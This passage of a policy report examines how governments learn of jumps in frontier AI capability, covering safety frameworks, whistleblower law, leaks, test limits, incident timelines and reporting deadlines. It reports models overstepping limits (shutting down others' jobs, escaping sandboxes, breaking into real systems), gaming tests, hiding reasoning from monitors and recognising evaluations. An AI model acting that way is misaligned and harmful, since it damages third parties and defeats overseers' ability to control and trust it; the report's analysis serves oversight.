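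The study probably understates how much officials heard, because a company that briefed the White House every month but never mentioned it in public would have scored zero. But Congress, like the researchers, cannot easily tell whether a company that says nothing publicly is keeping its promise.

Companies have since written similar promises into their safety frameworks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google did nothing to reduce it. Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities if all of these conditions hold:

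1. Google assesses that a model has reached a critical level.
2. The model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".
3. Sharing the information will help to make frontier AI safer.

The information may include the model's characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. Google published this version on 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind (2025) had used nearly the same words 14 months earlier, so the promise had not become firmer.

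The word "unmitigated" narrows the passage a great deal, because officials could expect to hear only about a model that Google thought dangerous and had not made safe. Suppose Google trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, guarded its weights well and let only employees use it. Google could reasonably conclude that it had dealt with the risk, and would then have no reason under this passage to tell anyone. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to give itself time to prepare. When a model reaches one, Google draws up an internal response plan. It says it "may engage" governments where appropriate, but does not promise to.

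Google's wording is fairly typical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Stelling and colleagues criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

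They found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. If a model turned out to be alarmingly good at something its developer's framework did not list, the developer would probably have made no promise about it. California can fine a large developer for not following its own framework, but it is hard to show a violation when the company has only promised to "aim" at something.

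### Sharing signs before a danger threshold

Several researchers want companies to report sooner. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that companies report the skills a model must have before it can acquire a dangerous capability. It arranges these skills in a "zoning taxonomy" that runs from basic abilities to unacceptable risk. For hacking, the zones might be finding a flaw in source code, writing a program that exploits it, and linking several such programs to take over a network. A developer would tell an AI safety institute as soon as it found one of these skills and before it released the model. The institute would guard the information more closely the nearer the skill was to unacceptable risk, and would alert institutes abroad that could keep the information secure.

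A model must have a true precursor before it can have the dangerous capability, but it may never develop that capability. If one in five reported precursors led to a dangerous capability within a year, officials would receive four false alarms for every useful warning. That would be manageable if each report led to a phone call, but much less so if each led to an emergency meeting.

More seriously, this scheme helps least when progress is sudden. If models gain one skill every few months, the first report might come a year before the danger. But the company will discover the early signs and the dangerous capability in the same week if a single round of post-training takes a model through all three zones.

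*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six "tripwires", capabilities dangerous enough to justify costly safeguards. One is the ability to dramatically speed up finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws. Mythos Preview came close to this capability and arguably had it. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion.

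Karnofsky's tripwires trigger safeguards rather than reports, and he leaves transparency to others. But his testing scheme suggests a good time for a company to call the government. He pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Because these are slow and expensive, companies would normally rely on cheaper tests, which any model that could pass a limit eval should also pass. A model that fails a cheaper test would therefore probably fail the limit eval too. If it passes, the company won't know whether it is that capable until it runs the limit eval. An official who heard at that point could help design or staff the limit eval.

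Clymer, Duan and colleagues wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. They recommend that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks found in models that only staff use. They also suggest that governments interview or survey technical staff.

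An agency could run a simple monthly survey asking 20 researchers at each large developer how much better their company's best internal model is than its best released one. On average, the next survey would come 15 days after staff noticed a jump. Their answers would also reflect abilities that nobody had written a test for. However, each company would have to agree to the survey, and with so few respondents, its managers might guess who gave which answer.

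### People who know each other

Many personal contacts begin when someone changes jobs. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. Collin Burns moved from Anthropic to CAISI in 2026 but stayed only briefly. Such people know which office to call and which claims to doubt. They may also go easy on a former employer or a company where they hope to work next.

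These contacts do not last long. Suppose three in ten people on each side change jobs every year. A contact between one official and one employee survives the year only if both stay:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

About half of such links would break within a year and three-quarters within two. If a company instead names three contacts, each with a 30% chance of leaving within a year, and the government keeps the list in a permanent office, the chance of losing all three in that time is under 3%. But when an official leaves, the list preserves only the contacts' phone numbers, not the official's sense of whether they tend to exaggerate.

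Security clearances help information flow in both directions, because officials can do little more than listen to an employee who lacks one. An official can tell a cleared employee that a model's new technique resembles a method used by a foreign intelligence service, and the employee can then look for other examples.

President Trump tried to strengthen these links with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It gave defence, energy and intelligence leaders 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These may include sharing threat intelligence, testing models together and helping companies vet their staff. Officials also had to begin setting up a reserve of non-government AI experts for agencies to call on. If lab researchers and NSA staff test models together every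 month, some news of the next model will probably come up in conversation.

The memorandum also directs defence and intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. Its stated purpose is to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. Early warning depends more on the gap between a company's internal model and what is available outside the company, so an agency could get every new product on the day of its release and still learn nothing beforehand.

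Another provision could cut off contacts. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One such policy is that no supplier may be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or modify it without the government's approval. The News International's *US plans to accelerate development and use of AI for national security* (2026) notes that the memorandum followed the clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence, but must report each one to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. A dispute over military use of a model could therefore end the relationship through which officials would have heard about its successor, unless an agency head was willing to defend an exception to the White House.

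### Employees who speak up

Employees may tell the government about capabilities or risks that their company has not disclosed. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on how the company is handling the report.

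An engineer who saw a model's hacking scores triple in a week might not qualify for whistleblower protection, because training models may not count as managing risk, and a high score in a secure laboratory may not yet be a specific danger. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law, but a jump in capability is not a violation.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover reports that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Companies could not make employees waive the protection. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

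In Europe, the AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. First tips are often vague, and an investigator who can't ask follow-up questions may have to drop them. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. That protection may do little for an employee in San Francisco, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

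### What the November leak told officials

SB 53 does not protect employees who talk to journalists, but many did so in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article of 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers. They also said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave their monitors a cover story. According to the sources, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

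An official reading this would have learned that a jump had probably happened at two named companies. The article omits test scores, the names of the models and the dates when staff first noticed the advances. "Cybersecurity" could mean anything from finding flaws faster to breaking into a defended power grid. The official also would not have learned how many employees could use the models, how well the companies protected the weights, or whether another part of the government already knew.

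More than two dozen sources are much stronger evidence than one, unless most of them heard the story from the same few colleagues. Worried employees are also more likely to call a reporter than contented ones, so the article may overstate how widely staff shared the fear. Some sources thought the control problem was fixable. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed having stronger models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

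Some of the best evidence in the article was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, so the proof was stronger evidence of the model's extraordinary mathematical ability than any anonymous quotation could be, though it provided little evidence about its ability to hack.

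Leaks also have drawbacks as a source of early warning. Foreign spies can read them in outlets such as Axios, and a company that has suffered a leak may tell fewer employees about its next model, leaving fewer people who could warn anyone.

### Would officials learn more from trust than from forms?

The case for informal contact is strong when both sides want it to work. A researcher can tell a trusted official that a new model "feels different" months before anyone could write that in a legal filing. A lawyer reviewing a formal report has good reason to delete every guess, but the guesses may be the most useful part. The Mythos briefings support this argument because they reached the White House weeks before the old federal reporting duty would probably have delivered the hacking results.

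But companies choose what to share, and they have their own interests. A warning that a model is dangerously powerful also advertises the model. A company may describe a rival's safeguards less generously than its own. Good relations with officials have also become commercially valuable. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that needs permission for its next launch has reason to please officials, and may play down a finding that could delay it.

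Anthropic's dispute with the government is a hard test of the argument for trust. The company briefed officials in March, the same month it sued the government, so contact continued despite the dispute. It may have done so more because it believed the government had to know than because the two sides trusted each other. Anthropic was also fighting a "supply-chain risk" label, so it had something to gain from appearing responsible.

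The news arrived quickly, but officials who had been briefed but had no access to the model did not know how much to trust it. A regular report with fixed questions would have helped, because officials could have compared Anthropic's answers with its earlier ones and with those of other companies.

A developer less interested in warning the government might have responded to the same treatment by referring every call to its lawyers. Requiring developers to file a short disclosure of major capability gains would cover that case, and friendlier companies could still call sooner.

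## What developers do not know about their own models

A briefing, a leak or a compulsory report can contain only what someone at the company has noticed. Developers often discover a model's abilities weeks after building it, and in 2026 some learned what their models had done only weeks or months later. Requiring developers to report does little to shorten this delay.

### Test scores as a lower bound

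To elicit what a model can do, testers can write better instructions, train the model further, let it compute for longer on each task, or give it tools and a "scaffold", the software that lets a model act over many steps. Nobody has time to try every combination, so a test result is only the best score that anyone has reached so far:

measured capability = highest score among the methods tried ≤ true capability

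A model's measured capability can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software around it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a test in which a model tries to make a demanding piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 made it 190 times as fast with the standard scaffold and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equal to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one as equal to 40 hours. The same model therefore seemed to fall just short of a day's work with one scaffold and to exceed a week's with the other.

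Test results also depend on what testers let a model see. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer software flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had access to the source code.

More computation per task can raise a score too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of hacking tests, so that it can compare results over time. Under this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When testers removed the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. Recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed limit hides more of a jump than of earlier progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that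 raising the limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. But AISI notes that beyond some point, testers pay for tokens that no longer improve the estimate.

Further training can change a model while its name stays the same. After its first test of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. The newer version took over the simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few attempts, it would lead by this much nearly one time in five by chance, even if both versions were equally good. More convincingly, it completed the simulation with industrial equipment, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable capability jumps do not always require a new model release.

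According to Epoch AI, the participants in Project Glasswing received the stronger version, while some outside benchmark results came from the early one. Anyone who relied on AISI's first report therefore underestimated the model those companies had.

Scores can also be too high. In two of Anthropic's research tests, Mythos Preview got good scores without doing the work properly, for example by training on the data the grader used. Anthropic checked the transcripts, found these runs and excluded them. Anthropic also found errors in its own tests. One bug had limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, and a grading error in a hacking test had marked some successes as failures. A score is a reliable lower bound of a model's ability only if somebody has made these checks.

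### Can developers forecast a new ability?

Developers can predict some results of a training run well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's pre-training loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success rate on part of a programming test from runs that used at most a thousandth. But OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

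Researchers disagree about how sudden such changes are. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, including multi-digit arithmetic. Scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these leaps came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score stays near zero until the model gets almost every digit right, even though the share of correct digits rises smoothly. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent leaps occurred under two scoring methods that give no partial credit.

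The same arithmetic applies to a cyberattack with many steps. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent and equally hard, it completes all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack with probability

P = p^32

At 90% reliability per step, the model finishes 3% of its attacks. At 96.3% it finishes 30%, and at 98.4% it finishes 60%. In this simplified calculation, the rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 requires reliability per step to improve by only about two percentage points.

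Schaeffer and colleagues probably have the better account of how such an ability grows, which is that the underlying skill improves smoothly. But an attacker breaches a network only when every step of the attack works, so the danger can still rise abruptly. A developer that tracks reliability at each step has a fair chance of seeing this coming, as long as somebody has thought to build a test for that skill.

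Forecasts from past trends have done worse. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which implies tasks 5.9 times as long after a year rather than 2.8 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell by how much, because both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set.

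The early signs Anthropic saw while training Mythos Preview were also only general. An official would need to know which specific abilities the model would have, and that is harder to forecast.

### What surfaced after Mythos Preview went into use

In Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, a team from several departments ran about a dozen kinds of check, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Over the following weeks, staff observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model.

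In one case, when a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, it shut down every similar job, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it put internal technical material on a public website. During one test, it broke out of a closed environment as instructed, but then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits in the system card that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed these versions, and that its 24-hour review did not catch the most concerning behaviour.

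A simple calculation helps to explain why. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event at least once, when it occurs at a rate of r per session, a tester needs about

n ≈ 3 ÷ r

sessions. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. A tester would need more than three million transcripts to have a good chance of seeing one. A whole company may produce that many in ordinary work, but a small group is unlikely to do so in a day. Anthropic also blamed the tests themselves, because its automated auditor struggled to imitate the very long sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred.

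Anthropic employees also overestimated Mythos Preview in the first weeks, making several claims that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only on positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had recognised.

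In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolds. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

An official who had surveyed staff in early March might therefore have heard about breakthroughs that later seemed smaller, and nothing about the reckless behaviour. Early impressions can still be useful, but a government that collects them should ask again a month later.

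### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was treating the situation as a possible test, although the model's output did not mention this. The company considered the rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe that it still understood the model reasonably well.

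That seems fair for typical behaviour. Recognising a test also does not prove that the model acted differently because of it. But good conduct in a test the model has recognised is weaker evidence than good conduct elsewhere. A model that deliberately did badly in such tests would also look less capable than it was. Anthropic included checks for deliberate underperformance in its 24-hour review.

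A model can also mistake the real world for a test, and that mistake contributed to real break-ins in 2026.

### The agent incidents of July 2026

AI agents are models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but there had been warning signs weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a training run had reached the internet against company rules by 26 May, and an internal team noticed activity of this kind at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were passing notes to one another, but on-call staff allowed the test to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

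After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software offline. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on the 20th and announced it on the 21st. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. A week after its announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also got into four accounts on other services during the same incident.

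Some OpenAI employees had therefore seen relevant evidence about eight weeks before the company connected it to an attack. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. The company failed to pass the information on internally as much as it failed to notice it.

Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to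 them. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The first search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to training failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Mythos 5 kept treating the real internet as simulated despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on the models' stated reasoning, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

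When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The experiment therefore cannot show how often they would do the same to a real target.

The people affected also heard late in a less serious case. On 18 July, while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, already marked as spam. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's model lines, so late discovery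 is also a problem with less advanced systems.

### Legal clocks that start with knowledge

Because the European and state reporting deadlines run from the developer's knowledge of an incident, the total delay is

time from event to report = time to discovery + legal deadline

| Event in 2026 | Happened | Developer recognised it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get out and attack Hugging Face | From 8 July | 20 July | 12 days |
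| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 182 to 242 days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | Up to 81 days |

Shorter reporting deadlines help most when a developer already watches its models closely. If a law had covered the fourth incident, a report under California's 15-day deadline would have arrived 197 to 257 days after the event. New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut this by 12 days, or about 5 to 6%. For the Hugging Face attack, the shorter deadline would have reduced the total from 27 days to 15.

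It may also be unclear when a company "knows" something. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the reporting period began on 20 July, when the company made the connection. A regulator could point to the alert of 27 June or to the employees who saw unauthorised internet access in May. New York's standard of reasonable belief favours an earlier date than a standard of actual knowledge would, but it does not specify whose belief counts. A law could specify that a company knows whatever anyone assigned to monitor its models knows. Companies would then have a reason to make sure that such news reaches management.

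If the reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, the company also has a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic searched its records, found four break-ins and published them, and now faces questions from the European Commission. If it had not searched, it might have had nothing to report, since neither of the victims it reached had noticed anything.

### Duties to look, and what looking costs

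A duty to report covers only what a developer already knows. Making it find out more takes a duty to look, and parts of that duty already exist in the EU's testing rules and in the safety frameworks that the American state laws make large developers follow.

One option is to require developers to review every record of a risky test. Before the July incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. If a company samples a share s of its runs, and an incident involves k runs, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

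1 − (1 − s)^k

A 5% sample has a 5% chance of including an incident that involved one run, and a 19% chance of including at least one run from an incident that involved four. Three of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single run. Reviewing every transcript is feasible if a filter that uses little compute comes first. In Anthropic's large search, the first stage flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. But a legal duty to review would have to specify which records it covers, because Anthropic's first search failed by leaving some out.

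Automated monitors make mistakes too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false alarms and left flawed ones in use for longer than they should have.

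Repeated testing during training would deal with the problem of the changing checkpoint. Ten attempts at each of AISI's two network simulations, at 100 million tokens per attempt, would use two billion tokens. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, that would cost $40,000 for each version tested. This is little compared with the tens of millions of dollars that a frontier model can cost to train, though specialist staff and new tests would add to it. A rule could require a new round of tests after a set amount of further training, and require the checkpoint, scaffold and token limit to be reported with every score.

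Independent testers, especially those with wide access, may find what a developer's own staff overlook. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, but Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

Outside testing has its own dangers. Anthropic's four incidents happened in exercises an outside partner built. In August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test that deliberately included internet access. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with stricter rules, including no internet access by default and continuous monitoring. During such a pause, outside testers, including those in government, cannot produce new results on hacking.

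The greatest disruption may come after a company finds a problem. OpenAI introduced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Earlier in the year, after finding faults in its training environments, it had frozen changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. In a separate security effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but still overlooked the weak monitoring of evaluations. A company that expects such disruption has another reason not to search thoroughly, which strengthens the case for making the duty compulsory for all large developers at once.

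A government office that receives a confidential report of a failure could also describe the type of failure to every other large developer, without naming the company, and ask each of them to check its records by a fixed date. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and according to Axios, Meta disclosed in the following weeks that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. These searches might not have happened if OpenAI had told only a government office, in confidence.

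## Reporting deadlines compared with the speed of a jump

After a developer notices what its model can do, the law may still give it days or months to tell a government. Whether that is too long depends on how quickly models improve. AISI's hacking tests provide some of the best public figures on this.

### How fast hacking ability grows

AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete, defined as the time an expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It then works out the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time under AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time to find how long this length takes to double.

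AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Others got similar results. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat AISI's trend, but AISI's tasks were too easy to measure by how much.

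In July 2026 AISI found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Applying the same increase to the February estimate would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. This is only a rough conversion, because the two estimates cover different sets of models.

If task length doubles every T days, then over a delay of t days it grows by

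growth = 2^(t ÷ T) − 1

| Delay | Doubling in 8 months | Doubling in 4.7 months | Doubling in 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (New York and Illinois incident reports) | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 15 days (California incident reports) | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| 42 days (Mythos Preview, internal use to announcement) | 13% | 23% | 39% |
| 92 days (a quarter) | 30% | 56% | 106% |

At the February rate, if a model could handle one-hour tasks at the start of a quarter, its successor could handle 94-minute tasks by the end. An official might reasonably decide that a 15-day deadline is good enough.

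### Why these percentages flatter the deadlines

The curve is smooth, but capability rises in steps because models arrive one at a time. If a single round of post-training makes a model capable of tasks eight times as long, that is three doublings, or 14 months of progress at the February rate. An official who hears about it one day late and one who hears 42 days late both learn of it after the whole gain has occurred, but the second has 41 fewer days to prepare.

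AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a recent example. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated network, with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview took over in the spring and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI was already sharing GPT-5.6 with selected companies by 26 June and announced in August that Astra had reached a critical cyber threshold. These two public signs were less than ten weeks apart, so a quarterly report could have missed the entire change.

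All-or-nothing results exaggerate how suddenly the underlying skill improved, but the people who built the test were still surprised. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the advance *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026).

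A prompt report can also be badly out of date if it relies on a weak test. AISI found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the best models' task length from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of growth at the February rate. An official who received the 2-hour figure on the day of the test would therefore be further behind than one who received the 14-hour figure three months late.

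### Periodic and event-triggered reports

Under periodic reporting, a developer sends a report every R days. A jump is equally likely to happen at any point between two reports, so the wait for the next one ranges from 0 to R days and averages R ÷ 2. If the developer also needs p days to assess the model, then

average delay = p + R ÷ 2

For a quarterly report with 14 days of preparation, this is the 60-day average calculated earlier for the state summaries.

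Under event-triggered reporting, the developer must report within d days of recognising the event. A developer that needed 14 days to prepare a periodic report would have to send one every two days for its average delay to match a 15-day deadline. An event-triggered report can be quicker because the developer can send a short alert before finishing its assessment.

An important advantage of periodic reporting is that reports are due on fixed dates. With an event trigger, someone at the company has to conclude that the event has happened, and lawyers can argue about that for weeks. Quarterly reports also give officials a baseline against which a sudden gain would stand out.

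### What starts each legal clock

The table lists the main deadlines for developers of frontier models, including those that take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The last column covers the case of a model that has become much more capable without causing harm, crossing a compute threshold or being released.

| Duty | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Does a capability gain alone start it? |
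|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Training computation passes 10^25 FLOP, or the developer knows it will | 2 weeks | European Commission | No, on the Commission's reading |
| EU model report, under the Code of Practice | Planned release in the EU | Before release | AI Office | No |
| EU serious incident, under the Code | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | No |
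| State incident report | A critical safety incident | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | State office | No |
| State report of imminent danger | An incident that threatens death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | No |
| State summary of internal-use risks | The calendar | Every 3 months, or another schedule | State office | No, though a summary might mention one |
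| State transparency report | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | By deployment | Public | No |
| Revised safety framework, in California and New York | A material change to the framework | 30 days | Public | No |
| Audit report, in Illinois from 2028 | Developer receives the yearly audit | 30 days | State office, with a public summary | No |
| Early access under Executive Order 14409 | Developer opts in | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | US government | It can make a model eligible, but access is voluntary |

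A gain in a model's capability does not by itself trigger any mandatory reporting deadline, even though lawmakers had such gains in mind. California's legislature wrote in the opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) that incident reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". New York's legislature used nearly the same words. Both legislatures then defined an incident mainly by harm or deception.

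The transparency report is the closest to being triggered by a change in capability, because a developer must publish a new one when it deploys a substantially modified version of an old model. But each large developer decides in its own framework which changes count as substantial, and a model kept inside the company doesn't require a report.

The state laws' compute threshold also determines which developers have any deadlines. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), on 26 January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers under California's law were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. When Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally four weeks later, outsiders could not have known whether any state deadline applied to the company.

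### A model released after six weeks

Suppose all these laws cover a developer in 2027. Its staff begin using a new model on day 0, recognise on day 8 that its hacking ability has jumped, and release it on day 42. Nothing goes wrong in between.

The European Commission received a notice estimating the training computation weeks before day 0. None of the incident deadlines applies. A state summary has about a 30% chance of arriving before the release, and it may not mention hacking. If the developer opts into the federal framework and day 42 is also when trusted partners get the model, American officials could have access from day 12. Otherwise, the first compulsory documents that must cover the model's risks are the EU model report and the state transparency report, which can both arrive on day 42, leaving no warning time before the release.

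Cutting California's incident deadline from 15 days to three would not help, because there is no incident to report. Under a new duty to report large capability gains within 15 days of recognising them, officials would know by day 23 and have 19 days of warning. With a 72-hour deadline, they would know by day 11 and have 31 days.

If the developer's safeguards hold, releasing the model does not immediately give everyone the ability. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Software companies and utilities might therefore have several months after day 42 before criminals could run an equally capable model without safeguards. Open-weight developers could take longer to match a jump than to match ordinary progress,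 but thieves could also steal the model much sooner.

### A model that never leaves the company

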